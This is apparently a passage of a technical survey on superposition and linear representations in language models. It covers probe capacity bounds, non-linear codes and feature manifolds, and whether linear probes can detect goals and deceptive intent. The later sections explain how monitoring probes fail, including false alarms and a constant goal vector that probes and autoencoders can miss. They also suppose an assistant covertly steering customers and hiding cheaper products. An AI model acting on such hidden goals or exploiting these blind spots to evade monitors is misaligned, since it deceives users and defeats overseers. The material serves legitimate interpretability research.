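Suppose at most k of the m features are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1, and we want to recover every strength from the activation to within a fixed error ε. Garg and colleagues compare how many dimensions this takes with and without requiring the probes to be linear.

Without the restriction, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from a small number of measurements. Counting explains the number, since there are roughly (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose which k features are active, and identifying one such choice takes about k log(m/k) bits. To use so few dimensions, we can write the features along random directions, which are very likely to give every sparse combination its own activation. We then search for the combination with the smallest total strength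 that produces the observed activation.

In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, an activation equal to the first direction could come from the first feature at strength 1 or from the other two at strength −1 each. Ignoring sign, the total strength is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the search picks the first feature. This search is non-linear and takes much more computation than a weighted sum.

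With linear probes, about k² log m dimensions are enough. The construction again uses random directions, and each direction serves as its own probe vector. The error stays below ε if every pair of directions has a cosine smaller than ε/k. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about (k/ε)². The factor log m appears because the cosine bound has to hold for every pair, and the largest accidental overlap grows with the number of pairs.

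Garg and colleagues also prove that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, whatever directions and probe vectors the model uses, as long as m is large compared with k³/ε². Their proof assumes a smaller d and finds an input that some probe misreads:

1. Put the dot product of every probe vector with every feature direction in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries have to be close to 1, and all the others are interference. Since every reading passes through only d numbers, the table has at most d independent rows.
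2. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with so few independent rows can't have small entries everywhere off the diagonal. The same applies to the smaller table for any sufficiently large group of features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. If every large group contains an interfering pair, there must be many such pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, shows that there are enough for at least 2k features to interfere with a single probe.
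4. At least k of these 2k features push the reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly those k are active, the probe reports more than ε of a feature that is absent.

Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even for probes that only have to separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't change this.

For a billion features and natural logarithms, the formulas give these widths:

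| Features active at once | Non-linear decoding, k log(m/k) | Linear probes on every input, k² log m | Linear probes on a typical input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 355 | 8,300 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 207,000 | 16,600 |

The formulas for non-linear decoding and for linear probes on every input omit constant factors, which can be large. For a tolerance of 0.5, the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 16k² log m dimensions, or 133,000 when k is 20. The figures for a typical input include these factors and assume the same tolerance.

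### Typical inputs

The bound for every input has to cover the case in which all the active features shift a reading in the same direction. With d = 4,096, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/64. If k = 100 features are active and all shift the reading the same way, the error is 100/64, or about 1.56, which is more than the full strength of the feature being read. If the shifts have random signs, most of them cancel, and the error is typically √100/64, or about 0.16.

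In general, the typical error is √(k/d). Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used essentially this estimate in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* to predict the loss of trained toy models, and the predictions matched well. For all billion readings to be within the tolerance at once, the largest of a billion random errors must be within it, and that error is about √(2 log m), or 6.4, times the typical one. Setting 6.4√(k/d) equal to 0.5 gives d ≈ 8k log m, or about 16,600 when k is 100.

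On typical inputs, therefore, the width that linear probes need grows in proportion to k, as it does for non-linear decoding. If the decoder only has to detect whether each feature is present, a non-linear decoder needs less width by roughly a constant factor. Its advantage is larger if the model needs precise feature strengths. Tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the width that linear probes need by 25, to about 414,000 dimensions.

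How these limits compare with real models depends on k, which researchers usually estimate with sparse autoencoders. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined 29 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. These autoencoders describe each activation with roughly 20 to 200 active features. By the formula for typical inputs, a model with a billion features can support about 25 active features at a width of 4,096, about 49 at 8,192, and about 99 at 16,384. So if k is around 100, a model a few thousand dimensions wide can't make a billion features linearly accessible at once, even on typical inputs.

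The next layer may not need to read every feature. Garg and colleagues point out that it takes only as many linear readings as it has neurons, which is in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a monitor for deceptive intent takes only one. With k at 100 and a cut-off at 0.5, interference sets off a single probe on about 7 in 10,000 inputs at a width of 4,096, and on about 3 in a million at a width of 8,192. If one input in 10,000 involves deceptive intent, the probe gives about seven false alarms for every real case in the narrower model, and about one for every 33 real cases in the wider model.

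These estimates assume that directions are random and that features occur independently. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested the first assumption on 40 released sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. The smallest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum for that many features and dimensions, whereas random directions came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum. Directions from autoencoders trained on a copy of one model with random weights also came close to the minimum, so the excess comes from what the model learned. A 20 per cent excess in squared interference raises the typical error by only about 10 per cent.

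Features that occur together are a bigger problem. Suppose the direction for deceit has a cosine of 0.3 with each of the directions for secrecy, persuasion and fiction. A spy novel might activate all three at strength 1, and a probe along the direction for deceit would then read 0.9 even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Researchers can reduce this error by choosing a probe vector at right angles to the directions of the related features, as with "cat" and "happy", but only if they know which features those are.

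### What gives way first

A model with too few dimensions for all its features may nearly drop some of them rather than represent them non-linearly. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with m = 10,000 equally common features, of which k = 50 were active on average. Every feature had a direction at large widths, but at small widths the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The width at which every feature gets a direction grows roughly as k log(m/k), the same rate as in compressed sensing. When some features are more common than others, the common ones get directions first.

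This suggests that a model without enough capacity will drop its rarest features rather than store them non-linearly. A rare feature might still survive if errors on it add a lot to the loss, since Elhage and colleagues found that importance also affects which features are kept. But the toy model can only represent a feature by multiplying its value by a fixed vector, so it couldn't have developed a non-linear code even if one had been better. A language model has many non-linear layers that could produce one.

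### Storing and computing

A model also has to compute its features, which takes far more capacity than storing them. Adler and Shavit consider networks that receive features in superposition and output m′ new features, also in superposition, each the logical AND of two inputs. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of such ANDs, depending on its weights. Specifying one list takes about m′ log m′ bits, which the weights must contain. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, the network can compute at most about n²/log n features.

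For n = 4,096, the limit is about 2 million features, ignoring constants, and doubling n raises it less than fourfold. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. The limit makes a shortage of directions even less likely, because the number of features a model can compute grows only about as fast as its number of weights. Increasing the number of features a thousandfold, from a billion to a trillion, raises log m from 20.7 to 27.6, so the widths that linear probes need rise by only a third if k stays the same.

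The limit applies to a design that has to handle any list, and a particular list can need a much smaller network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features with about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the basic version, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is positive only if at least two of them are active. A probe for "A and B" averages the neurons connected to both. Other active features will activate some of these neurons, but rarely many at once. However, Shi and colleagues note that the logarithmic factor in the basic version is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of the width a network needs.

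Hänni and colleagues' work also gives a reason for deep networks to keep their features cleanly linear. If each layer computes with slightly wrong readings, the errors can grow exponentially over many layers. Their solution is to alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, for example, a network can replace the reading x with

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

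This turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. With correction layers, a network of width d can simulate deep logical circuits of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

Correction works only if the readings are already close to the right values. The formula turns a reading of 0.4 into 0.3, which leaves most of the error in place. Having a flat boundary that separates the inputs with a feature from those without it also isn't enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way even when no MLP layer can make their AND separable. A network that builds features out of other features over many layers therefore benefits from linear accessibility with small errors. This argument for linearity gets stronger with depth, but it applies only to features that later layers combine with others.

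Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence that real models correct errors. Small changes to an activation barely affected the output in experiments on the language model GPT-2 small.

It is also unclear how often training finds such constructions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When it minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all of them about equally well. Language models train on a different loss, so we can't infer directly from either result what they do.

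Untrained networks can also make combinations of features readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that in a wide enough MLP with random weights, a linear probe can read the AND of any two input features, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the MLP's width. More probes will therefore succeed as width grows, whether or not the model uses what they detect.

### Does interference favour linear codes?

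There is an informal argument that limited capacity favors linear representations. When features overlap, every reading contains some interference, so a useful code has to tolerate it. Suppose turning on a feature adds 1 to a stored number x. A linear reading of x rises by 1, regardless of any interference already in x. A quadratic reading, x², rises by 1 if x starts at 0, but by 1.6 if interference has already raised x to 0.3. In a non-linear code, the effect of one feature depends on which others are active, so the code should be fragile when many features share the same space.

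Associative memories are a problem for this argument. These networks store many patterns and retrieve the one that best matches a cue. Suppose a cue matches one pattern perfectly, with an overlap of 1, and has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 1,000 others. If the network weights each pattern by its overlap, the interference typically adds up to about 3.2, which exceeds the match's weight of 1. If it uses the fourth power of the overlap, each of the other patterns contributes only 0.0001, so the interference is at most 0.1. With even steeper functions, a memory can hold exponentially many patterns.

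A defender of the argument could reply that dense non-linear storage helps a network memorize but not generalize. The network can draw sharp boundaries around cases it has memorized, but to handle new combinations of features it has to respond smoothly, and so accept some interference. However, some high-capacity memories that use dense non-linear storage also recover the right pattern from cues with many errors, so this kind of storage isn't always fragile.

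The associative memory in the example stores patterns as fixed vectors, like the feature directions in compressed sensing, and is non-linear only in how it retrieves them. Both cases suggest that interference favours linear storage with non-linear reading, at least when precision matters. The main argument for linear reading is still that it takes little computation, especially when many components use the same feature. Where saving computation matters less, features could be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, and a monitor might then need a non-linear probe.

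### Loss and width

Some researchers think that interference also explains scaling laws, the regular fall in prediction loss as models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the toy model in the case where nearly all features have directions. In a model of width d, the average squared cosine between random directions is 1/d. Since the loss comes from squared interference, it should also fall as 1/d, and in their simulations it did. They then fitted the losses of open-weight language models and found that the part that depends on width falls as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04). Doubling the width would divide that part by about 1.88, close to the predicted 2.

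If this is right, large models already rely heavily on superposition, and their features become easier to read as width grows. But Shi and colleagues argue that the match in exponents doesn't establish the mechanism. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the output vectors, which doesn't show what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The predicted exponent also changes if frequency drops steeply enough from common to rare features. Shi and colleagues would like tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

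The effect of width is also hard to isolate. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a transformer's number of weights is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. At a fixed number of weights, a model that is twice as wide has about a quarter as many layers. Widening a model without removing layers adds weights, which could lower the loss for other reasons.

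### How many features are active at once

If k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed, linear readings become more accurate as width increases. But the theory doesn't require k to stay fixed. It could increase if more capable models represent the author's likely motives or a gap in the argument, as well as a passage's language and topic.

Measuring k is hard because nobody has a complete list of a model's features. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder depends partly on settings that researchers choose. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in a toy model with 50 known features that the autoencoder mixes correlated features together if this number is too low or too high. The right number also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the toy model, an average of 11 of the 50 features were active at once, but only 7.6 of the 25 most common ones. The range of 20 to 200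 for Gemma is therefore only a rough guide to k, and a larger dictionary might give a higher figure. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

No one seems to have measured how k changes with width. If developers scale depth and width together, a model with 1,000 times as many weights is only ten times as wide. Ignoring logarithms, a guarantee that covers every input then still holds only if k grows by at most a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Readings on typical inputs stay as accurate as before if k grows by up to a factor of ten.

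If the smaller model has a width of 4,096 and k = 100 active features, the typical error is 0.16. At a width of 40,960, the error falls to 0.05 if k is still 100, stays at 0.16 if k is 1,000, and rises to 0.49 if k is 10,000. In the last case, interference alone would push a probe past a cut-off of 0.5 on about one input in six. Non-linear decoding probably wouldn't help either, since k log(m/k) is about 115,000 for m = one billion features, which is well above the width. The model would have to drop some features or spread them over the activations of more tokens.

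## Encodings that are not single directions

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and researchers have found several. Some are features that no linear probe can recover, while others are features that linear probes recover easily but that take up several dimensions.

### Position as magnitude

The clearest case of an unreadable feature comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and then output the symbols in order. When the network reaches the marker, its vector must contain every symbol and that symbol's position.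 Networks whose vectors had 48 entries repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, and larger ones did better.

The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and encode its position in the vector's length along that direction. A linear code would instead give each position its own set of directions. Suppose the symbols A, B and C have perpendicular directions, and the first symbol in a sequence gets length 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The vector for the sequence B, A, C is then (0.1, 1, 0.01). The network outputs the symbol with the largest entry, B. B then becomes the next input, so the network can subtract it, leaving (0.1, 0, 0.01), where A has the largest entry. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

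No linear probe can detect whether the second symbol is B. The probe must give B a larger weight than A to separate sequences that start A, B from those that start A, A. But the first symbol counts ten times as much as the second, so the probe gives B, A a higher score than A, B. Any cut-off that flags A, B therefore also flags B, A, whose second symbol is A.

Csordás and colleagues identified the code by trying to edit the stored sequence. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents with those from another sequence. Then they looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they added the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, scaled by a learned factor for the position. The table shows how often the network output the intended sequence after each kind of edit.

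| Entries in the vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaling by position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 entries seem to have learned only the onion code. Linear subspaces appear from 128 entries upwards, at first only for pairs and only about half reliable. From 512 entries, each position has its own subspace. The gates that control how much new input enters the vector are consistent with this account. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually together, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network with 1,024 entries, different gates close abruptly at different times, which fixes a separate group of entries for each position.

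The linear edits worked on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs, so their failure in the small networks that did wasn't due to a weak method. An ordinary non-linear probe, an MLP that tried to read the whole sequence at once, also failed, while a probe that removed each symbol after reading it got about 98 per cent right.

In the toy version, "B in second place" always adds the vector (0, 0.1, 0), so the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, and this encoding has only the first, like the one-entry code for three features. It breaks Olah's rule that a longer vector means a stronger feature, since here a longer vector means an earlier position. Because the fixed vectors are summed, researchers could edit the sequence by adding a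 vector even though no linear probe could read it.

The effect of width is encouraging for linear probes. Csordás and colleagues attribute it to capacity. A linear code has to keep nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position apart, which is hard in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions. They warn that language models also have far more features than dimensions, so similar codes might appear there. But an onion code only suits information that the network reads out in a fixed order. A transformer also has less need for one, because it keeps a separate activation for each token and attention can read any of them.

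### Circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two unrelated features together occupy a plane, so they needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is a place's latitude and longitude, while dog breeds with one direction each are an example of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, however it is rotated or shifted, knowing one coordinate of a point narrows the other to at most two values, and most points need both coordinates.

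Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The cyclic pattern in how these words co-occur explains the shape. To test whether the models use these circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer toward the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

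A linear probe can still read the day. Seven evenly spaced points are 51.4 degrees apart, so a probe vector that points at Tuesday gives these readings:

| Day | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Monday, Wednesday | 0.62 |
| Sunday, Thursday | −0.22 |
| Saturday, Friday | −0.90 |

A cut-off at 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. No cut-off could isolate the number 2 in the one-entry code because it lay between 1 and 3, but no point on a circle lies on a straight line between two others.

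A linear probe can only flag an unbroken run of days, because a straight line divides a circle into two arcs. It can detect the weekend but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". The cut-off is also reliable only when a single day is present. An activation containing both Monday and Wednesday at full strength reads 0.62 + 0.62, or about 1.25, on the Tuesday probe, which is more than Tuesday itself. The gap between the target and its neighbours shrinks quickly as the number of points grows, from 0.38 for seven points to 0.13 for twelve and 0.0009 for 150.

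Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The circles disprove the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are still mostly linearly accessible, since two weighted sums recover a point's position.

Encodings like these interfere with steering more than with reading. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each answer to questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" It then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated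 words sometimes became more likely than any day. This may be because, on the seven-point circle, the vector halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday correctly points between Tuesday and Wednesday but has only 22 per cent of its normal length. Adding more of a "Thursday minus Monday" vector therefore doesn't make the day steadily later.

### Curves in larger models

A feature manifold is a curved set of activations along which a feature varies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of one in a deployed model. It explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters on the line so far, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

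The model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe accounts for 98.5 per cent of the count's variance after the first layer. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position in this six-dimensional space with the one for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. Removing these six dimensions from the activations had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

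They give two reasons why one dimension isn't enough, the first of which is resolution. If 150 counts lie along a single ray, either neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart or the vectors for high counts must be very long, and normalization removes much of the benefit of length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

The second is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares two vectors by their dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, the dot product would be their product. A count of 48 would then give 2,400 with a width of 50 and 4,800 with a width of 100, although the second line still has 52 characters left. Suppose instead that each character turns a unit vector by 2 degrees. The count is then at 96 degrees and the two widths are at 100 and 200. The dot products are 0.998 and −0.24, so the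 larger one marks the line that is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve against the other in this way, with small offsets so that they respond just before the end of the line.

The model represents the result of the comparison almost linearly. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curved code supports an intermediate calculation, but the final decision is linear, as the arguments about readout would predict.

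Other curves also make more properties linearly accessible. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarizes a finding by Kantamneni and Tegmark that three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that interventions confirm its role in addition and subtraction. If a model stored numbers only along a straight line, no linear probe could separate even from odd, since 2 lies between 1 and 3. The helix has a component with period 2 that alternates between 1 and −1 as the numbers rise, so a linear probe can separate them.

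Most known examples are curves with one underlying dimension, or flat maps. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) adds a curved surface. At layer 66 of Mistral Large 2, the activations for stars and constellations lie on a sphere, arranged to match their positions in the night sky. A linear probe with a threshold selects a round patch of that sphere, so it can identify a constellation in much the same way as it identifies a day of the week.

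These cases show that curved codes also occur in larger networks. But they all encode quantities with an obvious shape, such as time, number or position, and the curves lie in a few dimensions that linear probes can read. They are not evidence that large models use codes like the onion, in which the information is present but no weighted sum recovers it.

### Probing for the wrong feature

A failed linear probe doesn't establish that a code is non-linear. In the Othello model described earlier, linear probes predicted a stone's ownership almost perfectly but did badly on its colour, which is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A linear probe that sees only ownership and turn can classify colour correctly for at most three of their four combinations, which limits its accuracy to 75 per cent if all four are equally common. The reported range of 62 to 75 per cent is consistent with that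 limit, although real activations contain other information too.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly began with probes and interventions and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities only after using a dictionary of sparse features to see what the model tracks.

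It can therefore help to look for simpler features that combine into the one we want. Someone who needs the colour of an Othello stone can read ownership and turn with two linear probes and combine the answers. The combined decoder is non-linear, but it is very small and people can check its steps. Csordás and colleagues also changed the features they looked for, moving from single symbols to pairs, and found linear codes in medium-sized networks but not in the smallest ones. No such search can rule out every alternative feature, but a non-linear code is the better explanation for the smallest networks, because the searches for single symbols and pairs both failed there while the scaled edits worked.

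### The bias in linear tools

Most of the evidence for linear features comes from methods that can find only linear features. Lee and colleagues list nearly forty papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify such a method, and six that report counterexamples.

Linear tools find only linear features, whether 990 of a model's 1,000 features are linear or only 600. A long list of successes is therefore weak evidence of what share of the features are linear. We would learn more from how often linear tools fail to find information that the model must have. The onion study found such a failure. The networks' success at the task showed that their vectors contained the sequence, but the linear method failed to find it, even though the method worked on comparable networks. A similar audit of a large language model would start with things the model can demonstrably do, and count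 how many of the quantities it needs for them have directions.

Linear tools can also make a curved code look like many separate directions. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from a company that develops methods for studying curved structure, says that sparse autoencoders tend to "shatter" a manifold. Its example is a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder breaks this curve into more than twenty features, with automatic labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" and others about correlation or human evolution, but none about rhyme. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models, also found that automatic labels often miss what a feature does in counting. The features respond most at a certain position in the line and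 less on either side. If researchers count each piece as a separate linear feature, they can mistake a curve for evidence of the strong hypothesis.

### The opposite problem

Allowing non-linear decoders, the obvious remedy, can make the results meaningless, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm and learn an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms activations so that some coordinates represent that variable. They copy those coordinates from one input's transformed activation to another's, apply the inverse map, and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm.

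Most studies use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes the test in any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.

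If every input has its own activation, an activation identifies its input. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. It can find the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and select an activation that produces the required output, so the map itself does all the work of the algorithm.

Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must answer "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm passed perfectly on test examples in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, it came close to passing only in a fully trained model.

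The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. In another of their tasks, even the non-linear map did no better than about 50 per cent for one algorithm, apparently because it was too small. As training went on, simpler maps also began to pass.

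So linear decoders may miss information that a network encodes, while sufficiently powerful decoders find structure that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how powerful a decoder should be, and note that researchers never settled the same argument about probes. Their results suggest some partial safeguards, such as running the same decoder on an untrained copy of the network and counting only the difference, or fixing the form of the code in advance. Csordás and colleagues fixed the form by allowing their edit only one vector per symbol and a simple rule for how its scale changes with position. When they also fixed the main parameters of that rule, accuracy on networks with 64 entries fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

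### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give false results. In the larger recurrent networks, the onion edit works about as well as the linear one, although the gates show that these networks store positions in separate entries. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show which code a network uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem, in which a linear map joins two unrelated directions in an activation. One direction separates inputs by some property and the other changes the output, so joining them can make the property seem to control the output.

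Their first example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a male subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a female subject a plural one ("the woman are"). Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second, s, determines the verb, which is plural if s is positive. Both nouns are singular, so s is −1 for each. We can describe the same activation with the coordinates u = g and w = s − g, an invertible linear change. For "man", u is −1 and w is 0. If we copy u = 1 from the "woman" sentence and leave w alone, s = w + u becomes 1, and the verb becomes plural. The change of coordinates makes gender appear to control the verb, although g has no effect on it in the model.

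Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in the language model Pythia-1b. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever two such directions exist and the inputs separate cleanly enough. They also prove a version for rotations, the more limited maps that most studies use, under stricter conditions.

Nobody would believe that gender rule, so it does little harm. The second example is more worrying because the feature was plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark had suggested looking for this step in language models. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map for Llama 3.1 8B under which copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of additions right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Interventions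 along the same carry direction could also change answers by amounts other than ten.

As another check, they plotted what the model outputs at each point of the plane. For the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the inputs lie in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the two parasite features, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the direction that changes the output.

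These results weaken the usual remedy for the limits of probing, which is to intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes. They make a case for also deleting the supposed feature and checking that the model gets worse at whatever the feature is meant to explain. Deletion can make a real feature look unimportant, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence rather than proof.

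## Whether the arguments reach goals and deceptive intent

The arguments for linear representations mostly concern features of text, such as its language or the gender of the next word. These features change from one input to the next, and many parts of a model use them. A goal may stay the same across inputs, be used by only a few parts of the model, or both, so we can't assume that the arguments apply to goals.

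An assistant that steers customers towards one company's products might represent that goal explicitly, as a variable in its activations that specifies which company to favour. Later layers would use this variable whenever they compare products, so changing it would change all of the assistant's recommendations. But training might instead have adjusted many separate circuits, such as one for laptops and another for phones, so that each favours the company. The goal would then be implicit in the weights, although the assistant might behave in the same way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls this kind of representation tacit.

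Their example is a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may play discovered attacks often enough that an opponent could exploit the habit. But the program needn't have a "discovered attack" feature, because each attack can come out of a separate search. The example only shows that a regular pattern of behaviour can arise without a single internal cause, and they don't expect language models to work in exactly this way.

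A goal also differs from an intention on a particular occasion. The assistant may intend to hide a cheaper product from one customer and have nothing to hide from the next, although its goal is the same.

The arguments from the residual stream and from linear readout are about how a model formats the information in its activations. They don't apply to a tacit goal, because it isn't kept in the activations, but they may apply to the intentions that the goal produces.

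### A goal that is always active

Even an explicit goal can be invisible to a probe. Suppose every activation contains the same goal vector g, so that f(x) = g + r(x), where r(x) is the part that depends on the input. A linear probe with weights w and constant c computes

w · f(x) + c = w · r(x) + (w · g + c).

The goal adds the fixed number w · g, which a different choice of c cancels. The probe can therefore classify inputs exactly as well as it could without the goal. A non-linear probe has the same problem, because g is the same in every example. Researchers also have no training examples without the goal.

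For instance, if a model's activations are (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 5) and (2, 1, 5), and the third entry represents the goal, then the difference between any two activations has 0 as its third entry. Principal component analysis misses the goal because it finds directions in which activations vary. A sparse autoencoder usually adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and that vector can absorb the goal component.

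The goal may still combine with a feature that varies between inputs. Let G be 1 if the model has the goal, and let O be 1 if the input offers an opportunity to pursue it. A neuron that computes ReLU(G + O − 1) is active only if both are 1. But if G is always 1, the neuron's output equals O. A probe can find this feature, but its output doesn't show whether the model would pursue the opportunity or only recognizes it. A harmless model might recognize the same opportunities to warn people about them.

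Training also puts little pressure on a model to store a constant goal in its activations. A shared direction saves computation when many components need the current value of something that changes. If the value never changes, each component can build it into its own weights. For example, if a neuron always receives 0.7 from the goal vector, adding 0.7 to its bias has the same effect. In models without biases, a fixed vector in the residual stream can do the same job, but it would mix the goal with every other constant influence. A goal that is active in every context may therefore be tacit, however many components it affects.

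Researchers can create the missing contrast by comparing two models. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes told the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly. However, probes could detect the effect of fine-tuning itself nearly as well, whatever the training data contained. This effect was largely distinct from the signal related to honesty, but the honesty direction's accuracy fell to near chance on paraphrased questions, and steering gave no reliable evidence that the direction affected what the models wrote. Comparing two models captures every difference between them, and the difference in goals may be a small part of that.

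Researchers could also look for the direction on inputs where the goal does vary. Language models learn to predict text from authors and characters who want different things, so the speaker's goal changes across the training data and affects many words. The model may well have directions for such goals. Researchers could find one using fictional characters, then measure how far the assistant's activations extend along it. This would work only if the model represents its own goal the same way it represents a character's.

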